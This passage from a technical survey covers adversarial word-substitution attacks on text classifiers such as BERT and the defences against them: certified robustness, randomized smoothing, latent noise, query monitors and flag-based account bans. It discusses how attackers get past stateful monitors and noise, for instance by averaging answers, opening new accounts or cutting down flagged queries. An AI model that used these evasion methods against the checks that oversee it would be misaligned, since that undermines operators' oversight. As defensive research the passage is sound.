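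Training therefore has to keep the network's bounds tight. It minimises a mixture of the ordinary error and the worst error the bounds allow. The boxes start very small and grow to full size during training. The network also learns to rearrange its word vectors so that synonyms fit into small boxes. Without that step, it never certified more than 52.2% of reviews in the development set.

With it, the best network was provably correct on 74.2% of IMDB reviews, whatever substitutes the attacker chose. The genetic attack left its accuracy at 75.0%, so an attacker with unlimited queries could have lowered it by at most another 0.8 percentage points. The same method could certify 0.1% of reviews for an ordinarily trained network.

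Training the classifier to withstand word changes lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% and took two to four times as long as ordinary training. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

Jia and colleagues also considered a simpler defence, giving all synonyms the same vector so that swapping them has no effect. But synonyms form chains, and grouping all the words linked by these chains would have put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

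Interval bounds work poorly in deep networks because each layer can widen them further. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that they gave no usable result for BERT.

### Voting over random synonyms

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the classifier's layers. It makes many random variations of a text, classifies each, and returns the most common label. If an attacker's change barely affects which variations come up, it can only slightly change how often each label appears.

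Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, replace every word with a random choice from a set of up to 100 related words. A word and its synonym have similar sets, and the certificate depends on how much they overlap. Let $q_i$ be the smallest overlap, as a share of the set, between the set for word $i$ and the set for any of its allowed synonyms. Even if the attacker changes every word, no class's share of the vote can move by more than

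$$1 - \prod_i q_i.$$

For example, suppose 20 words in a review have an overlap of 0.99 and the others have identical sets. Since $0.99^{20}$ is about 0.82, the attacker can take at most 18 percentage points from the top class and give at most 18 to another. The prediction is safe if the top class leads by more than 36 points.

Larger sets overlap more but include less suitable words. Ye and colleagues measured this trade-off with a convolutional network on IMDB.

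| Largest set allowed | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 words | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 words | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 words | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 words | 67.5% | 65.1% |

With BERT, SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. TextFooler had cut an undefended BERT from 91% to 20.1%, so the gain is very large against attackers who keep to the synonym table. Results depend heavily on the test, though. On Amazon reviews, SAFER certified only 24.9% with a convolutional network, and the 2022 paper on causal intervention found that SAFER added some robustness but lowered accuracy on unaltered texts from 96% to 82%. That paper's own method, which combines smoothing with interval bounds, certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews.

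### Three words out of ten

Zeng and colleagues object that a defender can't know the attacker's synonym table, and that some attackers misspell words instead. Their defence, RanMASK, classifies many copies of the text, each with most of its words hidden at random, and takes a vote. The certificate holds whatever the replacement words are, as long as the attacker changes no more than a certain number of words.

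If each copy of a ten-word text shows three of its words, there are 120 possible copies, and any particular word appears in 36 of them. An attacker who changes one word leaves the other 84 copies unchanged, and so can change at most 30% of the votes. A top class with more than 80% of the vote therefore keeps its majority.

If the attacker changes two words, 64 of the 120 copies show at least one of them, which is 53%. Even a unanimous vote could then fall to 47%, so no ten-word text can have a certificate for two changes at this masking rate. In general, for a text of $h$ words with $k$ visible and $d$ changed, the share of affected copies is

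$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k},$$

and the prediction is safe if the top class's share is above $0.5 + \Delta$.

Longer texts allow more changes. With four of 40 words visible, five changed words affect 43% of the copies, so a share above 93% is enough. Showing fewer words reduces $\Delta$ but makes the text harder to classify. The table gives accuracy on unaltered texts and the median certificate, which is the number of changed words that, according to Zeng and colleagues, at least half the texts can withstand.

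| Words masked | News stories | Film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2%, 1 word | 91.2%, 1 word |
| 70% | 94.5%, 2 words | 83.3%, 2 words |
| 80% | 92.0%, 3 words | 81.4%, 2 words |
| 90% | 91.1%, 5 words | 49.6%, none |

These medians rely on an approximation, so they are not proven guarantees. Not every affected copy originally voted for the right class, so Zeng and colleagues multiply $\Delta$ by the share that did. They estimate this share from randomly chosen positions, find it close to the top class's overall share, and use the overall share instead. But an attacker doesn't choose positions at random, so the approximation may not hold for the positions under attack.

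Suppose the top class has 75% of the vote in the ten-word example, or 90 of 120 copies. The shortcut estimates the possible loss as 0.75 × 30%, or 22.5 points, and certifies the text against one change. But all 36 copies that show one particular word may be among the 90. If changing that word switches all 36 votes to other classes, the top class keeps 54 votes, or 45%, and the prediction can change. The strict rule, with its threshold of 80%, would not have certified the text.

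Against actual attacks, RanMASK with 90% of the words masked had an accuracy on news stories of 55.1% under TextFooler and 41.1% under BERT-Attack, higher than any of the adversarial training methods. Part of this accuracy came from counting votes, which hindered the attacker's search. Accuracy was 11 to 12 points lower when the defence averaged the classifier's raw scores instead.

### Insertions, deletions and reordering

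These certificates cover only texts of the original length, so none of them holds if even a single word is inserted. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) designed *Text-CRS* to cover four kinds of change, using a different kind of random variation for each. For substitutions, it draws random synonyms as SAFER does, but picks closer ones more often. For reordering, it shuffles words within groups. For deletions, it shuffles the text and blanks out random words, and for insertions, it shuffles the text and adds random noise to the word vectors.

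At the best noise level for each test, certified accuracy averaged 90.2% over the four kinds of change, three datasets and two classifiers, compared with 91.2% for undefended classifiers on unaltered texts. The small gap is misleading because the 90.2% appears to include certificates of any size, and certified accuracy fell as Zhang and colleagues required larger certificates.

The insertion certificate is especially hard to interpret because it limits the distance between word vectors, not the number of words. At one setting, Zhang and colleagues estimate that BERT could withstand about 53% of random insertions from a word's five nearest neighbours, but only 11% of those from its 50 nearest. Huang and colleagues calculate that Text-CRS gives no guarantee against even one arbitrary edit for texts of more than two words.

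Their own method, CERT-ED, deletes words at random instead of masking them, so a copy no longer reveals how long the text was. It covers any mix of insertions, deletions and replacements up to a total of $r$. If $p$ is the probability of deleting each word, and the top class leads the runner-up by a share $m$ of the vote, the certificate holds for every $r$ with

$$p^r \ge 1 - \frac{m}{2}.$$

Since $m$ can't exceed 1, $p^r$ must be at least one half. With 90% of the words deleted, $0.9^6$ is 0.53 and $0.9^7$ is 0.48, so no text can have a certificate for more than six edits, however confident the classifier is.

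| Texts | Words deleted | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, CERT-ED | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 edits |
| IMDB reviews | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 edits |
| Spam and legitimate email | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 edits |
| Satirical and real news | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 edits |

At least half of the emails reached the maximum of six edits, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Emails probably contain many separate signs of spam, so a few surviving words are often enough to classify one. IMDB reviews are about as long, but their median was only two edits.

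### The results of 2025 and the cost of a thousand votes

A higher deletion rate would raise the ceiling, but short texts can't spare the words. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore delete more from longer texts. For a text of $n$ words, the deletion rate is

$$\max\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{n}\right),$$

where $k$ is about the number of words that survive in a text of average length. If the average is 230 words and the minimum rate is 90%, $k$ is 23. A 1,000-word text then loses 97.7% of its words, and the ceiling on replaced words rises from six to 29.

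In tests on Yelp reviews, IMDB reviews, emails and unreliable news, two versions of this method raised the average certificate size by more than 50% over CERT-ED and RanMASK. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by at most two points. The abstract emphasises a gain of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of altered texts that the median certificate covers. A gain of that size corresponds to only four or five more edits, because each additional edit in CERT-ED's results multiplied the number of texts covered by between a million and ten million.

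All the smoothing methods require a lot of computation. CERT-ED and AdaptDel classify 1,000 copies of a text to make one prediction and another 4,000 to certify it. RanMASK uses 1,000 and 5,000. Text-CRS needs only 100 copies for the prediction but 100,000 for the certificate. An operator can skip the certificate for most texts but must still run the vote for every query.

Sampling also weakens the guarantee slightly. A certificate from CERT-ED or RanMASK has a confidence level of 95% and applies to the vote over all possible copies, but the service classifies only 1,000 of them. If an attacker lowers the correct class's true share of the vote to 51% in a two-class task, a sample of 1,000 copies will give the wrong majority about a quarter of the time. An attacker who can repeat the query may therefore get a wrong answer within a few attempts, even on a certified text.

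Smoothing is more expensive with large language models, but *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) favors it for them because it works with any architecture. *CluCERT* (2025) describes a version that masks random words, fills the gaps with similar ones, and takes the most common answer. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank documents. The certified accuracies above all come from BERT, RoBERTa and smaller networks, so they are poor evidence of what smoothing could guarantee for a leading model of late 2026. Running such a model 1,000 times per text would also be too expensive for most uses.

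### Changes that no certificate covers

Successful attacks on undefended classifiers usually change more words than these certificates cover. BERT-Attack changed about seven words in a news story, while RanMASK's best median certificate covered five, even with its shortcut. On IMDB, BERT-Attack changed about nine words, while CERT-ED's median certificate covered two. The proof doesn't apply to attacks beyond the limit, but they may still fail because smoothing makes a classifier harder to fool in general.

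By contrast, SAFER and interval bounds cover changes to every word, but only to substitutes in the defender's table. The certificate doesn't apply if the attacker uses even one word from outside the table. Ye and colleagues suggest adding a general "unknown word" to every synonym set, but they didn't test this.

Certificates that allow any replacement also cover some texts that should get a different label. Zeng and colleagues give the example of the positive review "A worthwhile way to spend two hours". If a classifier had a certificate for one arbitrary change to this sentence, it would also have to label "A worthless way to spend two hours" positive. For short reviews, a large certificate would therefore show that the classifier ignores words that should change its label. This may be why sentiment classifiers get smaller certificates than spam filters. Synonym tables have an advantage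 here because they can leave out replacements that reverse the meaning.

Rewriting is outside all of these sets. Suppose an attacker changes "The film is a waste of two hours" to "You will want those two hours back". The opinion is the same, but the change takes seven edits to an eight-word sentence. A certificate for seven arbitrary edits to an eight-word review would cover almost any sentence of similar length, including enthusiastic praise, so no useful classifier could have one. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits is only a stand-in for a change in meaning. The rewriting attack on fact-checkers had no limit on edits and required only that the claim still assert the same thing. Nobody has yet turned that requirement into a set that a certificate can cover.

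## Random answers and monitoring of the query stream

A certificate holds no matter how many queries an attacker makes. An operator can also defend a classifier by making each query less informative or more expensive. The altered texts that would fool the classifier still exist, but the attacker may run out of queries, money or accounts before finding one.

### Labels without scores

The simplest defense is to return only the predicted class, without probabilities, which rules out score-based attacks such as TextFooler. But attackers can switch to label-only methods, which outperform TextFooler on both short and long texts when queries are limited. When Guo and colleagues allowed 400 queries per IMDB review, TextFooler fooled BERT on 40.3% of reviews, while the label-only attacks fooled it on 87.3%. With 1,000 queries, the rates were 75.0% and 93.3%.

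Hiding scores makes the altered texts worse. With 400 queries, successful attacks changed an average of 3.1% of the words with TextFooler, 4.2% with LBA and 14.1% with TextHoaxer. These averages leave out failed attacks, so TextFooler's advantage over LBA may be smaller than it appears.

Instead of withholding scores, an operator can distort them. One such defence for image classifiers, called AAA, shifts the scores to mislead attackers but leaves the label unchanged. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Under a label-only attack, one network's accuracy was 20.5% without AAA and 20.4% with it.

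### Noise inside the model

Randomness can make both scores and labels less reliable for an attacker. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes AdvFooler, a defence that adds a little random noise to the numbers that pass between a classifier's layers. The noise is fresh for each query, so the same text gets slightly different scores each time. The operator doesn't need to retrain the classifier, only to test it on a small set of labelled texts to find how much noise it can take before its accuracy falls by more than a chosen amount, such as one percentage point.

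The noise mainly disrupts the ranking of words. Let $h$ be the layers before the noise and $g_Y$ the rest of the network, which produces the true class's score. If the noise has variance $\nu$, the measured importance of word $i$ is still right on average, but it has a variance of about

$$\nu\left(\lVert\nabla g_Y(h(X))\rVert^2 + \lVert\nabla g_Y(h(X_{\setminus i}))\rVert^2\right).$$

The two gradients measure how strongly the score reacts to small changes in the hidden numbers, for the full text $X$ and for the text without word $i$. (The published formula omits the squares, apparently by mistake.) If an attacker queries the full text only once, the error in that answer shifts every word's importance by the same amount, so only the second term can change the order in which the words are ranked.

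Suppose deleting "terrible" lowers the score by 0.05, deleting "slow" lowers it by 0.03, and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 0.02. The measured difference between the two drops then has a standard deviation of $0.02\sqrt{2}$, or 0.028, and the attacker ranks the words in the wrong order 24% of the time. In one news story, the noise made "Yesterday" rank first instead of "Airlines".

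The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT. The attacks could make up to 50 queries per word of text.

| Texts and attack | Success without noise | Success with noise | Average queries without noise | Average queries with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories, TextFooler | 60.9% | 45.9% | 317 | 701 |
| News stories, BERT-Attack | 50.6% | 42.9% | 338 | 753 |
| IMDB reviews, TextFooler | 87.2% | 47.3% | 439 | 2,759 |
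| IMDB reviews, BERT-Attack | 90.4% | 55.8% | 367 | 2,645 |

Hoang and colleagues attribute the extra queries to the wrong rankings, which make it harder to find replacements that work. Failed attacks may also explain part of the increase, since an attack fails only after trying every option. Either way, the noise should help most against an attacker who can make few queries.

Accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews fell by only 0.2 percentage points. On news stories it fell by 0.5 or 1.5 points, depending on which of two inconsistent baselines in the paper is right. BERT classified the IMDB test set in 75 seconds without a defence and 77 seconds with AdvFooler. It took 1,752 seconds with RanMASK and 1,772 with SAFER, which classify many copies of each text and take a vote. AdvFooler's accuracy on IMDB under the TextFooler attack was close to SAFER's (49.1% against 50.5%), but AdvFooler offers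 no certificate.

These results depend on where the noise is added. Across five placements in BERT, accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler ranged from 25.6% to 49.1%, and the main results use the best placement. An operator who picked one without testing it might get much less protection. Adding the noise to an adversarially trained classifier raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 28.9% to 50.3% in one case.

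Noise also hinders label-only attacks that work back towards the original text. Near the boundary, a wrong label may be due to the noise alone, so the attack can move too far back. In a test of one label-only attack on BERT, noise cut the success rate from 38.1% to between 5.7% and 15.4%, depending on how strong the noise was.

That test counted a success only if the classifier mislabeled the text in at least three of five further queries. This is stricter than necessary for an attacker who needs to get only one message through. If the classifier mislabels a text 40% of the time, the text fails the test about two times in three, but an attacker who sends it three times has a 78% chance of getting at least one copy through.

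### Averaging out the noise

Attackers can reduce the noise by repeating each query $M$ times and averaging the answers, which divides the standard deviation of the noise by $\sqrt{M}$. In the example with "terrible" and "slow", ten queries for each shortened text reduce the chance of ranking the two words in the wrong order from 24% to about 1%. But ranking a 200-word review then takes 2,000 queries instead of 200.

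Hoang and colleagues tested this reply with a version of TextFooler that averages the answers it receives. The table shows BERT's accuracy under attack, so lower figures are better for the attacker.

| Defence and attack | News stories | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 36.8% | 11.9% |
| Noise, no averaging | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| Noise, averaging, same query limit | 70.2% | 59.7% |
| Noise, averaging, ten times the limit | 41.0% | 41.2% |

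(The paper's comparison of averaging attacks lists 40.7% instead of 49.1% for IMDB without averaging. That is the figure for BERT-Attack in the main results, so it is probably a copying error.)

With the same query limit, averaging weakened the attack because the attack ran out of queries before finding enough replacements. With ten times the limit (500 queries per word, or 21,500 for a 43-word story), averaging undid about two-thirds of the defence's benefit on news stories but only about a fifth on IMDB. Simple averaging is therefore impractical for an attacker with a few hundred queries.

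An attacker could save queries by ranking 200 words once, then repeating the queries only for the top 20, nine more times each. This takes 380 queries instead of 2,000, though it may miss an important word that ranked too low the first time. An operator could make exact repeats useless by calculating the noise from the text itself, so that the same text always gets the same answer. The attacker would then have to average over slightly different texts.

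Averaging worked better on images. Nguyen and colleagues found that it weakened a similar defence even when the attacker had no extra queries. Under the SignHunt attack with 1,000 queries, one network's accuracy fell from 43.2% to 27.1% when the attack averaged every five answers. Word-ranking attacks probably gain less because they must test every word before making a change, and averaging multiplies the number of queries this takes.

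Nguyen and colleagues also proved that the defense's effect depends on the size of its noise relative to the attacker's change. Changing more of the text at once should therefore make the signal easier to detect. The results for MAYA, an attack that paraphrases whole phrases as well as single words, fit this. On news stories, noise reduced its success rate from 94.8% to 77.5% and raised its average queries only from 173 to 199.

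### A record of earlier queries

Most black-box attacks send many versions of one input, and an operator who stores queries can look for this pattern. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a monitor of this kind for images:

1. Store every query from an account in a compact form, produced by a network that places similar images close together.
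2. For each new query, calculate the average distance to its 50 nearest neighbours in the store.
3. If the average is below a threshold, cancel the account and clear its stored queries.

The monitor's threshold was set so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger it. One attack needed 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections, while another needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both attacks triggered about one detection per 51 queries, which is close to the highest rate possible because the monitor needs 50 earlier queries for comparison.

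An attack on a short text can be completed in 50 queries, a tiny fraction of the number used to attack an image. LBA with a budget of 50 queries for a film review would finish before such a monitor could detect it. An attack that used 1,000 queries on an IMDB review would trigger about 19 detections, so the attacker would need 20 accounts.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a faster monitor. The monitor rounds the pixel values of an image, slides a window across them, and converts the contents of each window into a hash, a short code that changes completely if the contents change at all. It keeps a selection of these hashes as the image's fingerprint. The operator rejects a new query if its fingerprint shares enough hashes with that of any earlier query.

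Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries. It caught more than 90% of the queries in every attack but one. The monitor by Chen and colleagues caught fewer than 2% because it starts over after each detection. This difference matters when an attacker keeps opening new accounts. Rejecting every detected query cut the attack success rate to zero with Blacklight, but attackers who persisted against the older monitor succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

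Such monitors are weaker against attackers who disguise the similarity between their queries, and they can't detect attacks that make no queries. These attacks can also work on text. *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous* (2025) reports one with a success rate above 40%.

### Honest near-copies

Li and colleagues left language to future work, but their basic method is easy to adapt to text. An operator could hash every run of five consecutive words. A 200-word review has 196 such runs, and changing one word affects at most five of them, so at least 97% of the hashes still match. If an attack changes 14% of the words at random, about 47% of the runs stay the same ($0.86^5$). The signal is weaker for short reviews. A 20-word review has only 16 runs, and changing one word can affect five of them. A complete rewrite may leave no run unchanged.

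Near-copies are therefore easy to detect in long texts. The harder problem is that honest users send them too. A company may send the same receipt to thousands of customers with only the name and amount changed, replies quote earlier messages, and people resubmit a draft after correcting a few words. Blacklight relies on the fact that photographs from different users are rarely this similar.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed how detection depends on the spread of honest queries. Let $\alpha_{\text{det}}$ be the share of attack queries that a monitor detects and $\alpha_{\text{fp}}$ the share of honest queries that trigger a false alarm. Their bound is equivalent to

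$$\alpha_{\text{det}} \le \Pr\left[\lVert\delta\rVert \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{\text{fp}}}\right].$$

Here $\delta$ is the attacker's random change to an input, and $M$ is the average distance between two honest queries. $K_L$ and $K_U$ are the smallest and largest factors by which the monitor's measure of distance stretches the original one. If honest queries lie closer together, $M$ is smaller and the bound on detection is lower. Accepting more false alarms raises the bound.

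The formula holds because the operator must set the threshold below the distance between most honest queries to avoid false alarms. An attacker whose changes are larger than the threshold then escapes detection. In tests of Blacklight and another monitor on up to a million images, detecting more attack queries always meant more false alarms. Larger changes were harder to detect but gave the attacker poorer information about which direction to move in.

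The bound gives little information about actual detection rates. For images, it is usually close to 100%, because two unrelated photographs differ far more than two queries from the same attack. It uses only the average distance between honest queries. Two random emails may have almost nothing in common, which makes $M$ large, even though a small share of near-copies causes nearly all the false alarms. The theorem also assumes that the attacker adds continuous noise, which has no direct equivalent for words.

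Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a service receives a million legitimate queries a day and one attacker sends 500. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the operator gets 1,000 false alarms and at most 500 real ones. If receipts and form letters raise the rate to 2%, the operator gets 20,000 false alarms.

An operator can reduce false alarms by waiting for many near-copies before reacting, because few honest users send 50 versions of one text. But a threshold of 50 also gives every attacker 50 queries. An operator monitoring text must therefore accept either more false alarms or more short attacks than one monitoring images. Exempting known bulk senders would help, as long as attackers can't use their accounts.

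### What a flagged query costs

A spam filter's operator already has another sign of an attack, because most of an attacker's queries look like spam to the filter. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that such queries should count for more when researchers measure an attack's cost. They call a query flagged if the classifier assigns it to the bad class it exists to catch, whether or not the input is really bad. The cost of an attack is

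$$Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ counts all queries, including flagged ones, $c_0$ is the base cost of a query, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one. The second cost can be much higher because flagged queries may lead to a suspended account.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that 50% to 84% of the queries in existing label-only attacks on images were flagged. They then designed attacks that replace flagged queries with harmless ones. Suppose an attacker wants to find the boundary among 10,000 points on a line between an accepted image and a blocked one. Binary search takes about 14 queries, of which about half are flagged. Moving step by step from the accepted end may take thousands of queries, but only the last is flagged. A coarse search followed by a fine one takes at most about 200 queries, with two flagged.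 With step-by-step searches, one attack needed 2.1 to 2.4 times fewer flagged queries but 2.1 to 3.4 times more queries in total.

A word-ranking attack on text has no such choice if the filter has only two classes. The filter flags the original message and every altered version until one gets through and the attack ends. An attack that succeeds on its 300th query has therefore made 299 flagged queries.

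Label-only attacks that start from a heavily altered text send a mixture of flagged and accepted queries. The randomly altered texts are flagged until one flips the label. After that, restoring an original word gets the text flagged only if it brings back the correct label. An accepted text with 40 changed words is only 40 steps from the original, so a step-by-step search takes far fewer queries than it would for an image. Lowd and Meek's attackers found the boundary of a spam filter in much the same way.

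LBA's later queries are still mostly flagged. Guo and colleagues found that 28.8% of the texts LBA chose to send changed BERT's label on short film reviews. If the correct label were a filter's bad class, the other 71% or so would be flagged. For versions of LBA guided only by text quality or only by earlier label changes, 78% and 69% would be flagged, respectively. These figures exclude the queries for the random start and for restoring words.

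### A ban after ten flags

Suppose an operator closes an account after ten flagged queries. If no single deletion changes the label, TextFooler reaches that limit with the original text and nine deletions, before it can replace a word in any text of ten words or more. Halving the text doesn't solve this for long messages, since finding the first word to replace in a 200-word text takes 16 queries. Some of those queries may not be flagged, however, because deleting half the text may sometimes get it past the filter.

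With 71% of LBA's queries flagged, an attacker would reach ten flags and be banned after about 14 queries. On a 20-word review, the random start changes about eight words, which takes eight queries, seven of them flagged. The attacker can then make only about four more LBA queries before the ban, so the final text will probably still be heavily altered. On IMDB reviews, the random start against BERT changed about 43 words, so the ban would usually come before the attacker had any misclassified text.

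An attacker can continue from a new account. The table gives rough estimates of how many accounts each attack would need for one text. The estimates use published averages and treat the original label as the bad class. The last two rows cover an attack that uses obvious misspellings and the ten-query rewriting attack on fact-checkers.

| Attack and texts | Queries | Flagged queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
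| TextFooler, IMDB reviews | 1,134 | 1,133 | 114 |
| BERT-Attack, IMDB reviews | 454 | 453 | 46 |
| LBA, short film reviews | 50 | 37 | 4 |
| Misspellings, offensive tweets | 18.5 | 17.5 | 2 |
| Rewriting, factual claims | At most 10 | At most 10 | 1 |

If a new account costs $5 (an invented figure), each flagged query costs 50 cents. At the Amazon rate quoted earlier, TextFooler's queries for one IMDB review cost about $1.36, but its flagged queries add $566.50. The rewriting attack costs at most $5 in flagged queries, plus up to 50 cents for its language models. It is expensive by the ordinary price of a query but very cheap when flagged queries are counted, although it failed on most claims against modern fact-checkers.

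The ban therefore favours attacks that test large changes with each query or do most of their searching on a surrogate model. It also makes noise more effective as a defence. AdvFooler more than doubled the number of queries TextFooler made on news stories, and against a two-class filter nearly all of the extra queries would be flagged. An attacker who averaged ten answers to each query would be flagged ten times as often.

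A ban that is too strict will also catch honest users. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate messages, someone who sends 100 a day will reach a limit of ten flags in about ten days. Letting flags expire after a day would protect most such users, and an attacker with one account who stays below the limit would still need about four months to run TextFooler on a single IMDB review.

Mistakes also come in clusters, because a person whose newsletter is wrongly blocked may change a few words and resend it several times, which looks just like an attack. An operator could count only flagged messages that closely resemble each other. This would ignore scattered mistakes and the thousands of near-identical receipts that the filter accepts. The newsletter writer would still trigger the alarm, so a delay or a human check would be safer than an automatic ban.
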